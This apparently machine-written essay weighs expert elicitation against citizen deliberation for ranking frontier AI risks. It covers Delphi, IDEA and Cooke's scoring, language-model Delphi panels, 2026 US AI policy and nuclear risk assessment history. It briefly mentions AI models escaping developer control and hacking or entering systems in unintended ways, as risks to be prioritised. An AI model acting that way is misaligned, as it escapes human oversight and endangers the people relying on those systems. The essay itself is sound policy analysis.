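# Should Lay Deliberation or Expert Elicitation Set Priorities for Frontier AI Risk?

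## What it takes to set priorities among AI risks

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike programs that do one job, such as reading X-rays or playing chess, a frontier model can write software, answer a medical question and help plan a chemistry experiment. The systems that count as frontier change every few months as companies release stronger ones. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's Astra, but no longer include models from two years earlier.

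Frontier AI poses more risks than any government or company can work on at once. Criminals could use a model to break into a power grid or design a pathogen. A model could escape its developer's control. AI could also put people out of work or flood elections with falsehoods. Priority setting means deciding which of these risks get attention, money and rules first. A legislature sets priorities when it passes a law about one danger and not another, and a company does so when it chooses the tests a model must pass before release.

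Expert elicitation and lay deliberation both have defenders as guides to that choice. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting probabilities or ratings from specialists and combining them. In lay deliberation, ordinary citizens learn about a question, hear experts, discuss it and give a considered judgement. How well either method guides the choice depends a good deal on which part of the task it is used for.

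### The five judgements

Anyone who ranks AI risks makes five judgements, often without writing them down: which harms count, how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, how much risk is tolerable, and who must act. Likelihood is mainly a question of fact, while which harms count and how much risk is tolerable are mainly questions of value. Judgements about severity and responsibility involve both fact and value.

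Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks, and the design of their study illustrates most of the difficulties of setting priorities. They based their list of risks on earlier work by Slattery and colleagues, who had reviewed 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of the 1,725 risks in them into 24 groups. The list was very inclusive, but the scale for rating severity had ten areas of harm, and none directly covered harm to animals or AI systems. For the one risk that concerned the welfare of AI systems, the researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. The experts found this hard, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than any view of the risk's importance. Whether AI suffering should compete with human deaths for money is a value judgment,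 unlike the very hard factual question of whether AI systems can suffer, and the people who drew up the scale had largely made that judgment already.

Experts seem well suited to estimating likelihood, because whether AI-enabled attacks will kill more than a million people by 2030 is a factual question that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But there are no past events of this kind to count, so any probability is a degree of belief. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occurs. Nobody can check this directly for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

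Judging severity involves both counting harms, such as deaths or dollars, and comparing unlike ones. The same study used a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms and privacy. Treating the first two as equally bad implies a value of $100,000 per death. At the "substantial" level, the upper limits were 99 casualties and $100 million, or roughly $1 million per casualty. The scale therefore values a life at a tenth as much in a big disaster as in a small one, presumably as an unintended result of using round numbers. The researchers concede that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, since irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

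Tolerability is how much risk people are willing to bear for a given benefit. Two people can agree that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to release it, because one wants the medicines the model might help to find and the other thinks a company has no right to risk strangers' lives. More data about the model would not settle their disagreement. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, but they use 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and do not claim that it is an objective threshold.

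The remaining question is who must act. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into capability (whether an actor has the skills and resources to deal with the risk), causal influence (whether it causes or contributes to the harm) and obligation (whether it ought to take the lead). An engineer's expertise helps a lot in judging capability and causal influence. An engineer knows, for instance, that a cloud company can cut off a customer who is running a dangerous model on its machines, but has no special standing to decide whether the company ought to police its customers.

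### Why the line between fact and value blurs

Even estimates of likelihood involve value judgments, because someone must first choose which event to estimate and over what period. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years from late 2025, which favours dangers that could arrive soon over those that build up across decades. They also warn that small changes to the severity definitions could move a risk across their 10% threshold.

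The probability of a disaster also depends on what people do to prevent it. The experts in that study answered twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The researchers deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, and acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. Two experts who agree on every technical question could therefore still give different numbers because only one of them trusts regulators.

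Value judgements also depend on facts. How much risk people will accept depends on what they think they will get in return. Someone who would accept a small danger for a cure for Alzheimer's disease might refuse the same danger for a better search engine. If they are wrong about which is on offer, their judgement is wrong by their own standards. This is one reason lay deliberation includes hearing from experts.

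### A worked example with two risks

Suppose that a government has to rank two AI risks, and that deaths are the only harm that counts. Risk A has a probability p of killing 10 million people. Risk B has a 60% chance of killing 100,000. A simple way to score each risk is

score = probability × deaths^a

where the exponent a expresses how the government feels about large disasters. With a = 1 the score is just the expected number of deaths. An a above 1 expresses extra aversion to large disasters, because the score then grows faster than the death toll.

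Risk A kills 100 times as many people as risk B, so A ranks first whenever p exceeds 0.6 divided by 100^a.

| Exponent a | How many times worse 10 million deaths count than 100,000 | A ranks first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 1.24 | about 300 | about 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.06% |

If the best estimate of p is 0.3%, risk B comes first when a = 1 and risk A comes first when a = 1.24. The order switches at about a = 1.15. Neither an expert's perfect knowledge of p nor a citizen's firm view about a is enough on its own to rank the two risks.

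The obvious candidate for a is 1. This matches the advice in ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which Saeri and colleagues describe as prioritising risks by impact weighted by likelihood. It also treats every death alike, and a death is presumably no worse for the person who dies because millions of others die too. An exponent above 1 can, awkwardly, rank a risk with fewer expected deaths first. If a = 1.5 and p = 0.1%, risk A ranks above risk B, even though A carries 10,000 expected deaths and B carries 60,000. A government that followed this ranking and could remove only one of them would leave B in place.

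The argument for setting a above 1 is that a society can lose 100,000 people and keep functioning, while losing 10 million might cause the collapse of the hospitals, food supply and government that the survivors need. This argument is reasonable, but part of it is a factual claim about how many people would die. If a huge disaster causes further deaths through collapse, those deaths belong in the death toll, and anyone who includes them there and also raises a to account for them has counted them twice. That leaves a to express only an aversion to the size of the disaster itself.

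The choice of a does not always matter. If every serious estimate of p is above 0.6%, A comes first for anyone whose a is 1 or more. If every estimate is below 0.06%, B comes first for anyone whose a is 1.5 or less. People within that range of a can disagree about the ranking only when p is between these two values, but estimates for unprecedented events can easily span the whole gap. If ten experts put p at 0.01% and an eleventh puts it at 10%, their average is about 0.9%, which puts A first even with a = 1. Their median, the answer of the middle expert, is 0.01%, which puts B first even with a = 1.5. Statistics gives some guidance on whether to use the average or the median, but the choice also depends on which mistake one would rather make.

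The formula also has no term for the cost of reducing each risk. A government might sensibly spend its first million on the second-ranked risk if that one is cheap to fix. A ranking doesn't establish whether a risk is tolerable, either. Most people would probably find a 60% chance of 100,000 deaths intolerable wherever it ranked.

### Expert elicitation, committees and markets

People who run expert elicitations estimate quantities like p by choosing specialists, asking each of them the same precisely worded questions, collecting the answers separately and combining them by a stated rule. One common form is the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues, who ran three rounds, think the format reduces the influence of conformity and status. They also think it lets experts resolve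 differences that arose only because they read a definition differently, so the disagreements that remain are more likely to be real.

An expert committee also gathers specialists, but its members usually meet, argue and sign a joint text. A reader who finds "cannot be excluded" in that text cannot tell whether all ten members meant 1%, or nine meant almost 0% and one meant 30%. A forceful chair can also sway the other members. Committees are useful for tasks such as rewriting a bad question or drafting a policy, but they tend to hide the spread of opinion that someone ranking risks needs to see.

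In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Anyone with money can join, and nobody has to give reasons. Traders profit by being right, whereas most elicitations don't reward accuracy. This incentive works only if the question is settled while the traders still care about the payout, so it fails for human extinction, where a winning trader could never collect. The organisers of an elicitation can ask about events that nobody will ever be able to confirm, so the method can be used for the worst AI risks, but its answers are hard to check.

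### Lay deliberation, polls and consultations

Lay deliberation usually takes place in a mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lottery to reflect the population. Organisers typically invite people at random, then draw from the volunteers so that the group matches the country in age, sex, education and region. Over several days, the members read briefing material, question experts who disagree, talk in small groups and write recommendations. Participatory technology assessment is the use of lay deliberation to judge a technology and the policies for it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly, a large mini-public, on how fast AI should advance.

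Opinion polls measure what people think before any organised deliberation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, reported by The Straits Times in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), about 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. A politician can learn from this how the country felt that week. But the percentages don't show which harms respondents had in mind, or what they would think after two days with the evidence and the other side's best arguments. Because of its size, a good national sample does give a much steadier picture of the whole population than a panel of fifty can. Panel members also become less like the public as they learn more.

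In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and anyone may reply. Because respondents select themselves, trade associations and campaigners are heavily represented, while people with two jobs rarely take part. A stakeholder meeting is narrower still, since the organiser invites people to speak for particular interests. The White House lunch of 29 September 2026, at which President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies, was a very clear example. Members of a mini-public speak only for themselves, which makes it easier for them to change their minds during a discussion, but they also have no company or ministry under their control to carry out their recommendations.

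### Who sets the priorities in December 2026

For now, companies make most of the five judgements about their own models. The clearest example is OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its model Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the framework required stronger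 safeguards for it. OpenAI may have handled all this well, but it wrote the threshold, judged when its own model had reached it and was free to rewrite it, so it largely decided how much risk the public should bear. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and work to the labs' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival company or government.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed at the September meeting, leaves this arrangement mostly in place. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check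 the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. These dangers amount to a priority list, though nobody presented them as one, and the list omits job losses and disinformation. None of the four layers includes a role for structured expert estimates or for citizens.

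The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as formalized industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The accord gained deadlines in December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to set up their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

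*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the weakest of the three. Its original version of July 2026 scaled requirements to the size of the developer and included assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice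 into law.

The SAFE AI Act would take the most control away from the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so one official would judge which risks are tolerable. The bill would also partly settle who must act, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. When Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) in November, Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said that they were still seeking input on the text "from experts and safety leaders". The Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, much of the decision about which risks to act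 on would still depend on the companies' own thresholds.

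## How expert elicitation works and how its accuracy is scored

An official with the power to block a model would need people to estimate numbers like p, the probability of risk A in the worked example. Asking a few eminent specialists for their best guess is quick, but *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) lists many ways it can go wrong. People anchor on irrelevant numbers, rely on events that come easily to mind, look for evidence that fits what they already believe, and are too sure of their answers. The Delphi study and the IDEA protocol reduce these errors by changing how experts arrive at their answers. Cooke's classical model tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

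### The Delphi study

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts usually start from the same briefing and answer anonymously in rounds (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). Between rounds, a facilitator circulates a summary of where they agree, where they disagree and how the outliers reasoned. The rounds continue until the answers settle.

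The shared briefing prevents disagreements that arise only because one expert has seen a report and another hasn't. Because the first answers are private, nobody can anchor the group by speaking first. Anonymity also makes it easier for a famous expert to back down. The written reasons give the experts something better to respond to than the size of the majority.

Delphi's weak point is that experts may revise their estimates towards the group's either because they learned something or only because they are uncomfortable being the outlier. The final numbers look the same either way, so convergence is not evidence of accuracy. Delphi is also slow. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and NUREG-1150, a risk study of five American nuclear plants, took several hundred experts and several years. A panel this slow could easily finish assessing a frontier model after people have stopped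 using it.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi with two rounds and more conversation between them.

The experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for four things in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first presumably keeps experts from anchoring the range on their best estimate. Letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence, according to earlier research that Hemming and colleagues cite. The analyst then converts every range to the same confidence level, such as 80%. If an expert gives a range of 10 to 40 around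 a best estimate of 20 and is 60% confident in it, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of about 6.7 to 46.7.

In the discussion, the experts see each other's anonymous ranges, question the evidence and clarify what the question means. They don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, did not seek consensus, to keep peer pressure from distorting individual judgements. After the discussion, each expert makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines these estimates mathematically, so a persuasive or stubborn member cannot bargain over the result.

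Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef that monitoring programmes would soon answer. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups. For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would find per two-minute tow at Rib Reef. One participant had first written 60 and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. Another, who had misplaced the reef on the map, lowered their best guess to 4. The true figure was 0.14. Across the questions, group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both.

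The researchers found no clear differences in performance attributable to participants' professional or demographic background. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn that years of experience and publication records have been poor predictors of accuracy. A government that fills an AI panel with the most cited researchers may therefore get a knowledgeable panel whose estimates are no more accurate than those of a less distinguished one.

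### Cooke's calibration score

A test might identify good estimators if reputation does not. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts with seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the values the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values define four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them in the proportions q = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

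With N seed questions, and s as the observed shares of true answers in the four intervals, the score that Cooke (2013) sets out in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* is

calibration score = P(χ²₃ > 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/qᵢ))

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom, and an interval with no hits adds zero to the sum. The sum is zero if the observed shares equal the promised ones, and grows as they move apart. The score is then roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

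Suppose N = 10 and the four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. The statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)), or about 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds that about 83% of the time, so the score is about 0.83. If the counts are instead 4, 1, 1 and 4, eight of the ten true answers lie outside the expert's 90% range. The statistic rises to 27.25 and the score falls to about 0.000005.

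| Hits in the four intervals | What happened | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Close to the promised shares | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | No surprises at all | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Four surprises instead of about one | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | Truth always below the median | 15.97 | 0.001 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | Eight surprises | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would need half a surprise in each outer interval.

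An expert whose 90% ranges miss the truth on four of ten seed questions has done badly but still passes the usual 5% test. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 36% chance of failing the test with five seed questions and a 54% chance with ten. With ten questions, such an expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one.

Adding seed questions helps only if the questions are independent, and they often aren't, as *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows. If the questions concern the same indicator in several regions, one surprise can push many of the correct answers into the same interval of an expert's estimates. In Calleo's simulations, the ordinary score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three social science studies,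 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the exact number depends on how the dependence is modelled. Seed questions about AI would be very prone to this problem. If an analyst asked about next year's scores on ten benchmarks, one unexpectedly strong model could make a careful expert look wrong on all of them.

Catastrophic risks pose a further problem because quantiles of 5% and 95% test whether experts are right about one-in-twenty surprises, and an expert can be good at those but very bad at one-in-a-thousand ones. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 1%. The expert's estimates are too low by a factor of ten, but there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the error goes unnoticed.

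### From scores to weights

An expert can be well calibrated and still not know much, since someone who gives suitably wide ranges will contain the truth as often as promised. The classical model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. The information score is the average over all questions of

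Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of this range that the expert's interval i takes up. If the range runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, while quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score about 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Suppose the expert with narrow ranges had hits of 4, 1, 1, 4 and the one with wide ranges had 1, 4, 4, 1. Before any cut-off, their calibration scores times their information scores are about 0.000006 and 0.19, so the expert with wide ranges gets more than 30,000 times the weight. The information score makes much difference only between experts whose calibration is similar.

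Differences of this size are normal. Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In about a third of the studies, one version of the weights gave the same result as using the best expert alone. This may be statistically sound, but a minister would have some trouble explaining why the result from a panel of fourteen depended on only one member.

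The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead can give badly misleading results, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) show in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the distributions keeps both ranges as possibilities. Hemming and colleagues averaged endpoints in their reef study, so the two schools of elicitation disagree about this step.

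The range used in the calculation also matters for catastrophes. For a question with no known answer, the range ends 10% beyond the experts' most extreme quantiles. If those quantiles run from zero to 1 million deaths on a linear scale, the combined distribution gives zero probability to 10 million deaths. An analyst worried about 10 million deaths should ask the experts directly how likely that is.

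### Do the weights beat a simple average?

The obvious alternative is to give every expert equal weight, which is easy to explain and saves the work of writing seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to earlier comparisons and adds that they scored the weights with the same formula that produced them, calibration times information.

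Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already tested the method on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

In reply, Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result this strong would be about 0.001, although the two comparisons from each study used the same experts and so were not fully independent.

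Cooke also argued that Clemen's test was biased. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. They deserve equal weight, which gives a 50% forecast. But if the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32%. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction, so the weighted forecast always underestimates the missing result. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much it affected Clemen's 14 studies, where the experts and questions were more complicated.

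In a larger test of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and evaluated them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies, and their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights. Cooke and colleagues extended this test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of those studies, with a typical ratio of 1.63.

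This is good evidence that the weights help, but the gain comes from narrower ranges. Across the 49 studies, calibration on new questions was slightly worse with performance weights, at an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) An engineer choosing the thickness of a pipe may accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for a much narrower range. I expect many governments would prefer the wider range when a catastrophe is possible, because the worst mistake then is to rule out something that later happens.

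These tests still used Cooke's own scoring method. Using a different measure, Colson and Cooke report that the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting a few dozen studies, so far fewer than 75 million of them are independent.

Weighting only makes sense if some experts really are better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that differences between experts might be noise in about a fifth of the studies.

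Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question. Colson and Cooke say that the weights reward honesty in the long run, over many questions, but that offers little assurance when a panel answers only ten. The usual alternative is to score each forecast separately by its squared error, but Cooke objects that this can reward bad calibration. In his example, two forecasters give the same range of probabilities of rain over 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster scores higher, 0.835 against 0.665. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer the second forecaster. Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart are both valuable, and no single score can fully reward both.

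### Tetlock's political experts

The experts in Cooke's studies mostly answered questions about topics such as volcanoes, food poisoning and pollution. Forecasts about AI also depend on what companies and governments do, so the record of political experts is relevant. For *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005) collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. He reported that they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than well-informed outsiders. Roughly 15% of the events the forecasters called impossible happened.

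Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials did. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, from "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Many people on both sides of the argument about AI catastrophe are hedgehogs.

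These results are stronger evidence against trusting unaided pundits than against structured elicitation, because Tetlock's experts answered without a Delphi round or weights based on past accuracy. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, later won an American government forecasting tournament after selecting a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving zero weight to 98% of the participants. Organisers have since used tournaments for questions about AI, but selecting the best forecasters still depends on their record on questions whose outcomes are known.

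### Language models as a Delphi panel

Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing the human experts with language models. They had one model give separate estimates, with reasons, in five roles, such as malware analyst and security compliance officer. Another instance, acting as mediator, summarised the answers without names, and the five panelists then revised their estimates. The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The reported runs cost about $530 in total.

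To check accuracy, the researchers used three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of hacking and defence tasks with published success rates for various AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panels to estimate it from the others. The estimates from the two main models had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, against 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the benchmarks, so the panels were evidently using knowledge about the agents and not only patterns in the numbers.

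These accuracy tests used a single round, so they did not include the feedback and revision that define a Delphi study. The panelists' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers did use two rounds when they repeated three studies with human panels. On one question about malware, GPT-5.1 differed from a human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. On ransomware, the models were close to the humans on probabilities but much less close on counts. For the most capable AI in the study, the median estimate of the number of attackers was 27 from GPT-5.1, 175 from Opus and 30 from the humans. The models also differed from the experts on how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2300.

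One ransomware question shows how revision can make a panel worse. The human experts read it as asking for the average ransom among victims who pay, about $550,000. Most model panelists started from about $165,000, the average across all attacks, including those where nobody pays. One Opus panelist had used the intended reading and answered $575,000. After seeing the panel's average of $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000 on the ground that it had been an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, both panels started close to the human figure.

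Five roles played by one model are also not independent experts, so they can all agree and still share the same mistake. In the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and by 0.5 after mediation. The same role played by different models still differed by 4.4 points.

Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that their tests offer only partial validation, because the quantities that matter most have no observable true value. Agreement with human experts doesn't prove the models accurate, since both could be wrong and the models learned much of what they know from human writing. The success rates in the benchmarks could also be compared with many recent, similar cases, but an unprecedented catastrophe has none. An average error of five percentage points is small when the true rate is 40%, but too large to tell whether p is 0.06% or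 0.6%, the range in which the order of risks A and B was in dispute.

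## Expert risk estimates for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a disaster before one had happened, much as AI specialists do now. Reactors have since run for decades and the Space Shuttle has retired, so anyone can compare the experts' estimates with the outcomes.

The earliest estimate for reactors came from a poll of experts. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory studied an accident in which a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, and found that it could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, used the poll to put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The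 AEC admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its numbers

In 1972 the AEC put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge of a more careful attempt. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400.

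Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees to split a meltdown into smaller events whose probabilities were easier to estimate. An event tree starts with a problem such as a burst pipe and branches forward according to which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it.

One path to a meltdown began with a power cut. Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down, so the pumps must keep running. The team estimated that a plant would lose outside power about once in five years, that the backup water supply would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and that there was a 20% chance of power staying off for more than about an hour. Multiplying the three gives

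0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

or six in a million per reactor-year.

This multiplication works only if analysts estimate each probability given the failures that came before it. With outside power on, the backup water supply would fail 0.4 times in 10,000. In a power cut it would fail almost four times as often, because some of its pumps would then need diesel generators, and two neighbouring reactors shared one of those generators. Engineers call the failure of several systems from a single event a common cause failure, and an analyst who misses one can easily make a disaster look thousands of times less likely than it is.

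The team took failure rates from nuclear plants and other industries where it could, and used engineers' judgement where it couldn't. Adding up all the paths gave a core melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The team thought this could be off by a factor of five either way, so the true figure might be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Most meltdowns would kill nobody outright. The worst accident in the results, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. Respondents to the 1957 poll had judged an accident of about that size a thousand times more likely.

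The executive summary compared these results with more familiar dangers. A hundred reactors, for example, were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people. But the comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, because the team had no figures for the long-term effects of other disasters. The summary also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades. That is several thousand cancers, compared with fewer than ten early deaths at the same probability. Counting only early deaths therefore made reactors look much safer.

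Rasmussen's team wrote that "a broader segment of society" should judge whether the risk was acceptable. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the NRC, recounts that some AEC officials had hoped to use fault trees to prove reactors safe, and that the summary of the team's report presented its very low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

### The Lewis review

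Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its error range, a factor of five, was too narrow, but they couldn't say by how much.

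Lewis and colleagues' most striking example concerned the control rods that stop a reactor. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and knew that a single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred also makes the other two rods fail, all three fail one time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these models, so it took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and got one in a billion. The ordinary average is about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and recommended giving only upper and lower bounds when so little is known. They added that this step had drawn so much criticism because it was mathematically clear, and that it affected the final result no more than many other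 steps did.

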